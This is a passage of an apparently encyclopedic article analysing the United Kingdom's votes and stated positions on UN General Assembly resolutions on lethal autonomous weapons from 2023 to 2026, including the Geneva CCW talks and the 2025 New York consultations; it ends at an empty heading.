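# The United Kingdom's votes and statements on UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons, 2023–2026

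## How the UN votes on autonomous weapons, and why the UK prefers the Geneva talks

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition. Since 2023 the UN General Assembly in New York has voted every year on a resolution about these weapons, and the United Kingdom voted in favour in 2023, 2024 and 2025. British governments have argued throughout this period that the subject should be dealt with in Geneva by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

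### Two votes in New York

A draft resolution on weapons starts in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. All 193 UN members sit on the committee, so the same states vote twice, once in committee in the autumn and again some weeks later in the full Assembly, known as the plenary. Only the plenary vote turns a draft into a numbered resolution. A draft passes by majority, and no state has a veto. The first resolution on this subject, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), or Resolution 78/241, came before the committee on 1 November 2023 and passed the plenary on 22 December.

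Members can also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph before the vote on the whole text, so a state can support a resolution and still oppose part of it. The paragraph may be preambular (giving the resolution's reasons) or operative (numbered, and requesting or deciding something). In 2023, Russia announced that it would vote against the draft and four of its paragraphs, and abstain on the other paragraphs put to a separate vote.

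States may put their reasons on record in an explanation of vote, which often matters more than the vote itself. The record of the UN General Assembly First Committee (2023) shows that the United States supported the draft but said the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it). It also said it did not want a "parallel process", meaning a second set of talks on LAWS outside the CCW. Its vote alone would not have distinguished it from a state that wanted a treaty at once.

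These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can use them to direct the UN's own work. It can ask the Secretary-General for a report, as it did in 2023, or convene talks. Talks in New York can produce a treaty text that a majority adopts over the objections of a few states. That happened with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and ten years later Cuba was still complaining to the committee about a "premature vote". A new treaty binds only the states that join it, but a state that opposes the treaty cannot stop others from writing it.

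### Consensus in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which its parties attach protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Each state chooses which protocols to join, and a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the CCW would be another protocol. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal by objecting.

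Since 2017 the CCW parties have discussed LAWS in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them. Other states and organisations attend as observers. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles that the group had affirmed. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. International humanitarian law governs the conduct of war and includes the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Other principles concern legal review of new weapons, hacking, and the risk that terrorists acquire them.

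The eleventh principle describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the issue, one that seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that the principles had reaffirmed the GGE as the "only and best forum", which is a much stronger claim than the agreed wording supports.

In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the agreed elements include a characterisation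 of LAWS, requirements for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

### British policy when the first draft arrived

In autumn 2023 the main statement of British policy was an annex to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry wrote that the UK had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and did not intend to develop any. It said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable and could not be used in compliance with humanitarian law.

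This still allows some weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The ministry counts it as human involvement if a person either supervises the system in real time or sets its limits beforehand. It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. The ship's defences may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than any human could react.

The ministry preferred international "norms of use and positive obligations" to a ban. It expected agreement on technical definitions to be hard, worried that advances in technology would make rules redundant, and wanted all the key actors involved. It named the GGE as its "primary avenue" for discussion. It did not explicitly reject a treaty, but it did not propose one. British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the ministry's acceptance that there is a line machines should not cross, but in *New UK Government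 position on “autonomous weapons”*, published by the British campaign group Article 36, they complained of a lack of detail and leadership.

On 1 December 2023, between the two votes in New York, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, its report on AI in weapon systems. The committee called for "swift agreement" of an effective international instrument and a ban on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and said the UK should lead efforts to achieve both. It also asked the government to define a weapon as "fully" autonomous if, once switched on, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator.

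In the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers refused the definition for reasons that were as much tactical as conceptual. They argued that in the international debate any official definition tends to become the starting point for a treaty banning whatever falls under it, which would threaten British defence interests at a time of Russian aggression. They also argued that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate research while building unsafe weapons themselves. In response to the Lords' proposal for an international instrument, the government said that existing humanitarian law was an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" and that the GGE was the most appropriate place to take negotiations forward. Critics cited in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on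 military AI* thought the reply merely confirmed a course ministers had already chosen.

The United Kingdom made its fullest legal argument later in 2024, in its *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. The government argued that humanitarian law already covers every weapon, and that states must already check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. It concluded that there is "no gap" for a treaty to fill. United States officials made the same argument in their submission that year.

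The UK and the supporters of a treaty agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether its general duties are enough when each government works out for itself what those duties require. Austria, a leading advocate of a treaty, warned the preparatory committee in 2026 of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The UK partly accepts this concern, since it has asked the GGE to write an authoritative statement of how humanitarian law applies to LAWS, but it doubts that the statement needs to be a treaty.

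### The draft articles of March 2023

The UK and its partners had already written an alternative. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States offered the GGE a set of non-binding standards in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The same governments followed it with *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which Poland joined as the seventh sponsor.

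The seven articles follow a weapon from design to use:

- **Design.** States must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Developers must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as the law requires. The suggested means include rigorous testing, legal review, and limits on the types of target and on how long and how widely the weapon operates.
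- **Use.** Commanders must intend to strike military objectives and must not authorise an attack when they expect excessive civilian harm. They should weigh feasible precautions such as warnings, monitoring, or a different time and place. One clause runs the other way: commanders may need to consider an autonomous weapon precisely because it could be the more careful choice.
- **Accountability.** States should train their personnel, provide controls that operators readily understand, keep a responsible chain of human command, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

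Much of this is specific, and some of it would be demanding in practice. But under Article 7 the text neither creates legal obligations nor permits departures from any, so a state that adopted the articles would only be accepting a detailed account of its existing duties. The text prohibits only weapons that, on the sponsors' reading of the law, are already unlawful to use.

The draft articles also contain a working definition of autonomous weapons, which the Lords later proposed word for word and the government rejected. The sponsors had limited the definition to "the purposes of these draft articles", which have no legal force. This probably explains why the government, which fears that definitions are the first step to a ban, accepted it there but not from the Lords.

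### Has the position changed?

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 did not change the UK's position in substance. Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, told the Commons in June 2025 that compliance with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential" as the armed forces adopted more AI-enabled weapons (Westminster Brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*). In a working paper for the CCW parties that November, the United Kingdom (2025) called the convention "the best forum" and the rolling text the group's best opportunity to fulfil its mandate. In September 2026 its delegate told the preparatory committee that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the work, and asked for a new mandate that could command broad support.

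In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The UK did not join them, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. In October 2026, an Irish-led group of 50 states asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol during 2027. The UK did not join that call either, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Both groups wanted to negotiate inside the CCW, so the choice of forum cannot explain the UK's absence, but reluctance about a treaty may.

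### How good is the case for the CCW?

Supporters of the Geneva talks usually cite expertise first. The United States told the First Committee in 2023 that the CCW draws on diplomatic, military, legal and technical experts from all interested states. The GGE's record supports this to a degree. British officials who had attended since its inception reported a "significant step change" in the discussion once the group had a rolling text. But a government can send the same lawyers and officers to New York. A decade of shared work would be harder to move, though that seems too small a reason to call the CCW uniquely suited.

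A stronger argument for the Geneva talks is that, as Russia pointed out in 2023, all the key states working on such weapons take part in the GGE. Those states also sit in the General Assembly, but other states can outvote them there, so this is really an argument for deciding by consensus.

Landmines show that a weaker rule agreed by consensus can reach a country that a ban does not. India has stayed out of the Mine Ban Convention, which states negotiated outside the CCW. But it told the First Committee in 2023 that it had joined the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which takes account of the defence needs of states with long borders, and had stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find. The British working paper of 2025 adds that the protocol has become more relevant because more states will soon have no other treaty limits on their mines. The protocol is also the best evidence for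 the claim that the CCW balances military need against humanitarian concern.

The drawback of the Geneva talks is that the most reluctant party decides where the balance lies. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes to the GGE's 2026 report and that important paragraphs had disappeared. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites Stop Killer Robots' count that 130 countries support a binding instrument and only about a dozen oppose one. Yet Russia kept the word "negotiate" out of the final report of the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Even routine business can be cut short. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The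 UK said it was disappointed.

The UK replied in its 2024 submission that the consensus rule is "crucial", since any rules would need to apply to all countries developing such systems and all of those countries must therefore negotiate them. This argument has some merit, because a treaty that restrained the UK and its allies but not Russia would put them at a disadvantage. British diplomats have also acknowledged that Russia's conduct has led some states to reconsider humanitarian disarmament treaties they had already joined.

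But states that agree to a text by consensus may still not join it. The UK became a party to the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war only in November 2024, two decades after its adoption, and was the 99th state to do so, according to the United Kingdom's *Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). The UK also belongs to the Mine Ban Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty, although Russia is in neither, and it urges other states to join the Mine Ban Convention. Its view that an agreement needs to include every military power is therefore a judgement about autonomous weapons, for which it has given reasons, and not a general rule of British arms control.

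The other weakness of the CCW talks is their membership. They involve 128 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, which leaves out about a third of the UN's members. The UK's 2025 paper urges those countries to accede "without delay" and mentions that British officials had raised the matter with a number of states that year. In the meantime they can attend as observers, who can speak and suggest wording, but only parties take decisions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes a consultation that the GGE's chair held especially for observers in January 2026. Observers' participation can also be challenged, and a dispute over their rights disrupted the first day of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

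## Resolution 78/241 of 2023: a yes vote without a speech

The first resolution on autonomous weapons gave states outside the CCW a way to put their views on record. Austria submitted it to the First Committee on 11 October 2023, as draft L.56. The states behind it came from several regions and included Germany, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023). In the two-page text, the Assembly does not call for a treaty or negotiations on one.

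Campaigners had wanted the UK to back the initiative. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, written ahead of a 2023 hearing, argued that the government must already know of it, and that it would not be good enough for a minister to say he was still making up his mind. The UK did not sponsor the draft resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) lists 43 sponsors, including Austria, but not the UK or any of the other six governments behind the draft articles of March 2023. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway all sponsored the resolution, so NATO membership does not explain these absences.

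### What the Assembly asked for

Most of the resolution is preamble. The UN General Assembly first affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, in particular the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. It recognises that new technologies might help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances". It then lists possible dangers, including an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of these weapons to non-state groups.

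The Assembly welcomes the "ongoing and valuable work" of the GGE in Geneva. It also acknowledges work elsewhere: a 2022 Human Rights Council resolution, four conferences that governments held in 2023, the contributions of the Red Cross, campaigners and industry, and the Secretary-General's New Agenda for Peace. Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The Assembly recognises his "efforts" but does not mention the deadline.

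The four operative paragraphs contain everything that the resolution requires anyone to do:

1. The Assembly stresses the "urgent need" to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the GGE.
2. It asks the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to submit a report with the replies annexed.
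3. It asks him to invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry as well.
4. It puts lethal autonomous weapons systems on the provisional agenda of its next session.

The words "in particular" made the GGE the main forum but not the only one. The report would go to the General Assembly "for further discussion by Member States", and the agenda item provided for that discussion in New York. Türkiye told the committee that it appreciated amendments emphasising the CCW's role, so the sponsors had already made some concessions to the convention's defenders.

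### How the UK voted

The committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. The plenary adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the UK again voted in favour, according to the UN General Assembly's roll call. The majority was smaller mostly because 26 states did not vote in December, compared with 16 in November. Madagascar and South Sudan also moved from yes to abstention, and Niger from no to abstention.

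Members also asked for separate votes on eleven of the thirteen paragraphs, all except the one on possible benefits and the one that praises the GGE. The totals below, in the order yes-no-abstain, come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023).

| Paragraph | Subject | Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | International law applies | 148-1-12 | 139-1-12 |
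| Preambular 3 | Challenges of new military technology | 151-0-11 | 139-0-12 |
| Preambular 4 | Arms race and stability | 149-1-13 | 137-1-14 |
| Preambular 6 | Human Rights Council resolution | 148-5-8 | 137-5-9 |
| Preambular 7 | Conferences of 2023 | 147-4-11 | 136-4-12 |
| Preambular 8 | Red Cross, civil society, industry | 152-0-12 | 140-0-13 |
| Preambular 9 | New Agenda for Peace | 152-0-13 | 138-0-14 |
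| Operative 1 | Urgent need, role of the GGE | 154-0-12 | 140-0-13 |
| Operative 2 | Report with states' views | 150-0-16 | 139-0-14 |
| Operative 3 | Views of other organisations | 152-3-9 | 139-3-10 |
| Operative 4 | Agenda item for 2024 | 154-3-9 | 140-3-10 |
| Whole text | | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 |

The UK voted yes on all eleven paragraphs in committee, according to the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). Reaching Critical Will gives vote totals for the plenary but does not name countries. Between committee and plenary, abstentions rose by at most one on any paragraph and votes against did not rise, so the UK is unlikely to have changed its vote on any of them.

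The UK's votes on individual paragraphs are more revealing than its vote on the whole resolution, because states could signal doubt about parts of the text and still support the whole. Poland, a fellow sponsor of the draft articles, abstained on the paragraphs about technological challenges, stability and the New Agenda for Peace before voting for the resolution. South Africa abstained on the request for a report, telling the committee that the CCW parties had already made their views known and that the report would be expensive, but it also voted for the whole. The UK instead supported both the report and the new agenda item, the two parts of the text that would bring the subject back to New York.

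It gave no reason. Seventeen states explained their votes on L.56, and the UK was not one of them, either in the verbatim record or in Reaching Critical Will's list. This was not the UK's habit that autumn. It explained its vote on a draft about the legacy of nuclear weapons, and on several nuclear and space drafts the United States spoke for itself, the UK and France together. On autonomous weapons the United States spoke only for itself. (All this concerns the vote. The committee had held its thematic discussion of conventional weapons earlier, on 23 October.)

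The statements of the UK's allies do not establish the UK's own view of the resolution. Several of them praised the draft articles and named the UK as a sponsor, but they did not all say the same thing about the resolution, and sponsoring a proposal together in Geneva does not commit states to the same view of a text in New York. The UK may have thought that its allies had already made the points it would have made, but this is a guess.

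### Why defenders of the CCW voted three different ways

Most of the states that did explain their votes considered the CCW the right place to discuss LAWS, yet some of them voted yes, some voted no and others abstained.

Those who voted yes expected the resolution to help the GGE. The United States thought the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the group's work if the report was balanced and sought progress by consensus. Australia thought the report could lend "additional impetus" in Geneva by drawing on a wider range of views, and Japan hoped for "new inputs". Poland considered it crucial to keep language tying the subject to the GGE and thought the draft did this well enough. South Korea seemed the most wary. It called the GGE the "central and unique forum", warned against undermining it, and said that an "arbitrary deadline", probably a reference to 2026, would not help.

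Russia read the same two pages as a plan to move the discussion out of the GGE. Its votes on individual paragraphs fit that reading. It abstained on the report itself, but voted against inviting outside organisations to contribute and against the agenda item. India also voted no, and complained that "parallel mandates" duplicate effort and resources. Its paragraph votes suggest that it objected to the preamble at least as much. It opposed the preamble's paragraphs on international law, stability and the Human Rights Council, but did not vote against any operative paragraph. In its speech, India objected to concepts that states had not agreed on, such as regional stability, and wanted to keep the emphasis on the word "lethal".

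China abstained, arguing that new discussions in the General Assembly would harm the existing process and that the sponsors had confused lethal autonomous weapons with autonomous weapons in general. Türkiye also abstained because it still saw a risk of "a parallel and competing process" after the amendments. Israel likewise warned against a parallel forum.

Defenders of the CCW voted differently because some expected the resolution to contribute to the GGE's work and others expected it to compete with the group. Their attitudes to a treaty do not explain the split. China told the committee that it supported negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons once conditions were right, but it abstained. The United States thought the time was wrong for treaty negotiations, but it voted yes. Pakistan wanted a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and also voted yes, because it thought other UN bodies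 could complement the GGE.

Both sides could find support in the text. It mentions the GGE twice, each time with approval or priority, but the report goes to the Assembly and the item is on the Assembly's agenda. Russia was also right that some of the resolution's supporters hoped it would lead further, although the campaigners cited here do not speak for Austria. Stop Killer Robots regretted that the text did not call for negotiations but described it as "lighting a path towards a legal framework". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), released that January, urged the states that had voted yes to promote treaty negotiations and praised the Assembly as a forum where any UN member can contribute.

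The first evidence supported the yes voters. On 17 November, about two weeks after the committee vote, the CCW parties agreed on the GGE's new mandate, with up to 20 days of meetings across 2024 and 2025. Russia and India must have allowed this, and the resolution had evidently not wrecked the Geneva talks. Russia's forecast proved more accurate over a longer period, since a year later the Assembly called for consultations in New York.

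### The UK's reply to the Secretary-General

The resolution gave the UK a second chance to explain its position. On 1 February 2024, the UN's disarmament office wrote to all member states to ask for their views. The Secretary-General's 179-page report, dated 1 July, covers the replies that had arrived by 25 May. It first summarises them, generally without naming states, and then reproduces them in full in an annex, including four pages from the UK.

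The United Kingdom defined "fully autonomous weapon systems" as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability, and wrote that no state should develop or deploy them. It did not define LAWS. Some other states drew on the Red Cross's working definition, which covers any weapon designed to select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. The ship defences that the Ministry of Defence gave as an example in 2022 would fit the Red Cross definition but not the British one.

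Nobody can apply the British definition without first deciding how much human involvement is appropriate, and governments disagree about that. A state could probably accept the UK's prohibition without giving up any weapon it wanted to keep.

In its reply to the Secretary-General, the UK wrote that human involvement must result in "meaningful human control", a phrase that most supporters of a treaty also use. But it measured this control by what British policy, ethical principles and humanitarian law require, and said that its form would vary with the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat, the time available and the risk of unexpected behaviour. It also said that qualified people should be able to "influence, direct or limit" a system at many points in its life, from procurement to use. Other states had proposed more concrete measures, including the ability to limit a weapon's targets,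 area and duration of use, and to interrupt or deactivate it. The UK's reply contains no such list, although the draft articles the UK had sponsored do.

The UK was clearer about who is responsible for the result: the trained operators who use a system and the commanders above them. In its view, developers must build systems that users can rely on, but command accountability does not pass to them.

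To support its "no gap" argument, the UK cited Articles 36 and 82 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which respectively require states to review new weapons and to make legal advisers available to commanders. The UK also argued that autonomy could improve compliance, since better evidence and quicker analysis might help commanders protect civilians.

The Secretary-General's summary contains a good reply to the point about Article 36. No provision specifies how states should conduct these reviews or requires them to publish the results. Unpredictable weapons are also harder to review. So one of the UK's main safeguards is a procedure that each government designs for itself and that outsiders usually cannot check. The UK did ask the GGE to develop technical and governance standards, which might help but would not by themselves open the reviews to scrutiny. The UK also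 did not mention human rights law, although it had voted for the paragraph affirming that this law applies to autonomous weapons.

The UK restated its preference for the GGE and called the group's current mandate a positive basis for progress. It proposed that the group examine how human involvement and accountability apply in different kinds of use, describe how people and machines should work together throughout a system's life, and set the standards just mentioned. The Secretary-General's summary includes very similar wording among the tasks that states suggested for the GGE.

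Even in writing, the UK did not explain its vote. It did not say whether the General Assembly should discuss the subject at all, and unlike the United States it did not warn of a parallel process. But it treated the Assembly's report as a way to send proposals to Geneva, which is what Australia and Japan had hoped the report would be. This is the best available evidence of why the UK voted yes, though it is indirect and dates from half a year after the vote.

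If that was the UK's reasoning, the report only partly served it. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* says Guterres set out the split between states that wanted to keep the discussion in the CCW and states that wanted to pursue a treaty elsewhere. It also cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 47 states that expressed support for some form of prohibition or regulation, and lists the UK among prominent countries that remained opposed to a treaty or undecided. Given its legal argument, the UK seems to have been opposed rather than undecided. Guterres repeated his call for treaty negotiations. A second Human Rights Watch release, *Killer Robots* (August 2024), argued that states would have to open negotiations in a new forum to finish by 2026.

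## Resolution 79/62 of 2024 and the New York consultations

In 2023 the UK voted for a report and an agenda item, neither of which required states to hold separate talks outside Geneva. Austria's second draft, L.77, provided for two days of informal consultations on LAWS in New York in 2025, open to every UN member. This was much closer to the "parallel process" that defenders of the CCW had warned about, so the vote was a harder test of the UK's preference for Geneva.

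### What was new in the text

Austria submitted the draft on 17 October 2024. According to UN Press' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, Austria told the First Committee that the text built on the previous year's and responded to the Secretary-General's report. The committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024), lists 28 sponsors, including Austria and the State of Palestine but again not the UK. The first resolution had 43 sponsors, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which did not sponsor the 2024 draft but voted for it.

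The Assembly tied the consultations to the GGE's work in Geneva. Participants were to consider the Secretary-General's report "in full complementarity with" the GGE's mandate and in a manner that "supports the fulfilment" of it, but they were also to take up parts of the report that the GGE might not yet have discussed in detail. Stop Killer Robots, which quotes the passage in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), expected this to allow discussion of ethics and human rights, and urged states to use the talks to prepare for treaty negotiations. Governments that wanted to protect the GGE and campaigners who wanted to raise neglected topics could both cite the resolution.

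All UN members could take part in the New York meeting on equal terms, whether or not they were parties to the CCW. It would also be open to observer states, international organisations, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. Stop Killer Robots wanted a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". Informal consultations do not take binding decisions, so there would be little to block.

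In Resolution 79/62, the UN General Assembly also added international criminal law to the bodies of law that it affirms apply to autonomous weapons. It reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law, which was already the British view. It also noted the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" for states to urgently conclude a treaty prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, whereas the 2023 resolution had recognised only his "efforts".

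The Assembly noted the call for negotiations but did not endorse it or make one itself. Human Rights Watch (2024) blamed this on vigorous opposition from a few states, "notably the United States".

### Yes on all nineteen paragraphs

The committee approved L.77 on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The plenary adopted it as Resolution 79/62 on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against both times. The UK voted in favour both times, according to the committee's report and the General Assembly's plenary roll call.

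Human Rights Watch took the record number of yes votes as a sign of "wide and growing state support". Most of the increase came from higher turnout, as only 9 states did not vote in the plenary, compared with 26 in 2023. The share of participating states that voted yes fell from 91.0 to 90.2 per cent. Poland, which had voted for the first resolution, and India, which had voted against it, both abstained on the second.

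Russia and Israel requested votes on parts of the text, and the committee voted separately on 19 paragraphs: preambular paragraphs 1 to 4, 9 to 13 and 15, and operative paragraphs 1, 2 and 6 to 12. The UK voted in favour of all of them.

Operative paragraphs 7 to 11, on the consultations, each received between 131 and 135 votes in favour. Preambular paragraph 13, on the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, received 135, and every other paragraph received at least 142. The six paragraphs with the least support also divided the seven governments that had sponsored the draft articles of March 2023. The table shows how those governments voted in committee, according to the UN General Assembly.

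| State | Calls for a treaty (preambular 13) | Consultations (operative 7–11) | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poland | No | No | Abstained |
| Republic of Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Abstained | Yes | Yes |

The UK's vote for the treaty paragraph is surprising. The United States, which shared its "no gap" argument against a treaty, abstained. Abstaining would have carried little diplomatic risk for the UK, since four of its partners abstained on that paragraph and still supported the resolution. The UK probably read the paragraph as a statement of fact about what Guterres had said, or thought the preamble was not important enough to make a public point about. The vote should not be taken as a sign of warming towards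 a treaty, because the UK's later papers contain no statement to that effect.

The votes on the paragraphs about the consultations are better evidence, because those paragraphs led to a meeting. Canada and South Korea supported the resolution but withheld their approval from the New York talks, an option the UK did not take.

Reaching Critical Will gives the plenary vote totals for each paragraph but does not name countries. On each of the six contested paragraphs, votes against fell by one and abstentions rose by one. A single state, most likely Poland, could account for all of these changes, and there is no evidence that the UK changed its votes.

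### A vote without stated reasons

Reaching Critical Will lists ten explanations of vote on L.77, and none is by the UK alone. The United States spoke for a group that may have included the UK, but the list does not name its members. The list is also incomplete, since it omits an explanation by Russia. It is therefore less certain than in 2023 that the UK gave no explanation.

On 29 October, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it would support the resolution. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, answered a week after the committee vote that the UK had joined "161 other states" in voting for it (there were 160 others). He gave no reason for the vote, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2024).

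Campaigners suggested that the UK had helped to weaken the text and then voted for it. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few "highly-militarised states" had demanded changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope. Acheson (2024), in *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, pointed to France, the UK and the United States, but did so in a rhetorical question and did not say what British diplomats had asked for, so the charge remains an allegation. It would be consistent with the votes, since a government that had secured the wording on complementarity would have little reason to abstain on the consultations.

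Acheson also accused the three governments of a double standard, because they had criticised Russia for trying to keep states in a "stagnant debate" on outer space while, in Acheson's view, doing the same on autonomous weapons. On the day of the L.77 vote, the UK was promoting its own draft on responsible behaviour in space, which the committee approved by 166 votes to 8, with 5 abstentions. According to UN Press, the UK representative spoke of an urgent need to break a long impasse and argued that legally binding and political measures complement each other.

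The comparison has some force. The UK was evidently willing to take an arms control problem to the General Assembly, over Russian and Chinese objections, when it thought other talks had stalled. Supporters of a treaty on LAWS give much the same reason for going to New York. The UK could reply that the GGE had not stalled in 2024, since it had begun work under a new mandate only that year.

### Russia's case against the consultations

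Russia voted against all five paragraphs on the consultations. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the GGE by launching a "parallel discussion track" in New York under the pretext of inclusivity. Russia said the meeting had no "added value" because the GGE already discussed every aspect of the subject and was open to states outside the CCW. It also complained that the draft switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", focused on the dangers of such weapons and overemphasised human rights and ethics.

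Much of Russia's position overlaps with British policy. Both governments prefer the CCW, and Russia's view that humanitarian law "does not need to be modernized or adapted" is close to the UK's own. They differ on human rights law, since the UK voted for the paragraph affirming that it applies. They also evidently differed on whether two days of talks in New York would damage the GGE.

Russia was right that the sponsors wanted a discussion in New York with new participants. Its argument that this would do harm was weaker. If the GGE already covers everything and admits everyone, a short meeting elsewhere mainly wastes time and money. A better argument would have been that states will compromise less in Geneva if they expect to get a treaty in New York. That could still happen, but the consultations did not stop the GGE from adopting its 2026 report by consensus, which Russia could have blocked.

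India abstained, making a milder form of the same objection. It believed that the GGE was already addressing the "full range of challenges and concerns" (Indian Mission to the United Nations, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2024).

### Two days in New York

The consultations took place at UN Headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* reports that 96 states took part and calls the consultations the first international meeting specifically on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York.

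The programme followed the compromise in the resolution. It began with a high-level opening, whose speakers included Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger. The chair of the GGE then had a slot to brief delegates on the work in Geneva, followed by an introduction to the Secretary-General's report. Delegates next discussed legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations in turn, and then regional and global conferences on the subject, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

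The UK joined a statement that Sean Minehan, an Australian diplomat, delivered on the first day for 21 states. The states, listed in the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), include six of the seven sponsors of the draft articles (all but the United States), as well as France, Germany, Italy and several other European countries.

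None of the 21 had sponsored L.77, and they had disagreed about whether to hold the meeting. Twelve, including the UK, had voted for all five paragraphs on the consultations. Seven had abstained on all five, Italy had abstained on one, and Poland had voted against them. The group split again four months later over whether the GGE's rolling text was ready for negotiations.

A joint statement by such a mixed group is a poor guide to the views of any one member. The UK had already set out its own position on a treaty, human control and the GGE in its 2024 reply, which was annexed to the report the delegates had come to discuss.

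The consultations did not produce a treaty text or a mandate to negotiate one, and the resolution had not asked for either. They were meant to widen the discussion beyond the GGE's agenda and to let delegations that do not attend the GGE learn about the subject and take part. Acheson (2025), in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS*, judged that they had done both. The 96 states that took part make up half of the UN's membership but are fewer than the CCW parties, and the total does not show how many of them do not attend the GGE, which would be a better measure of the second aim.

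### The separate resolution on military AI

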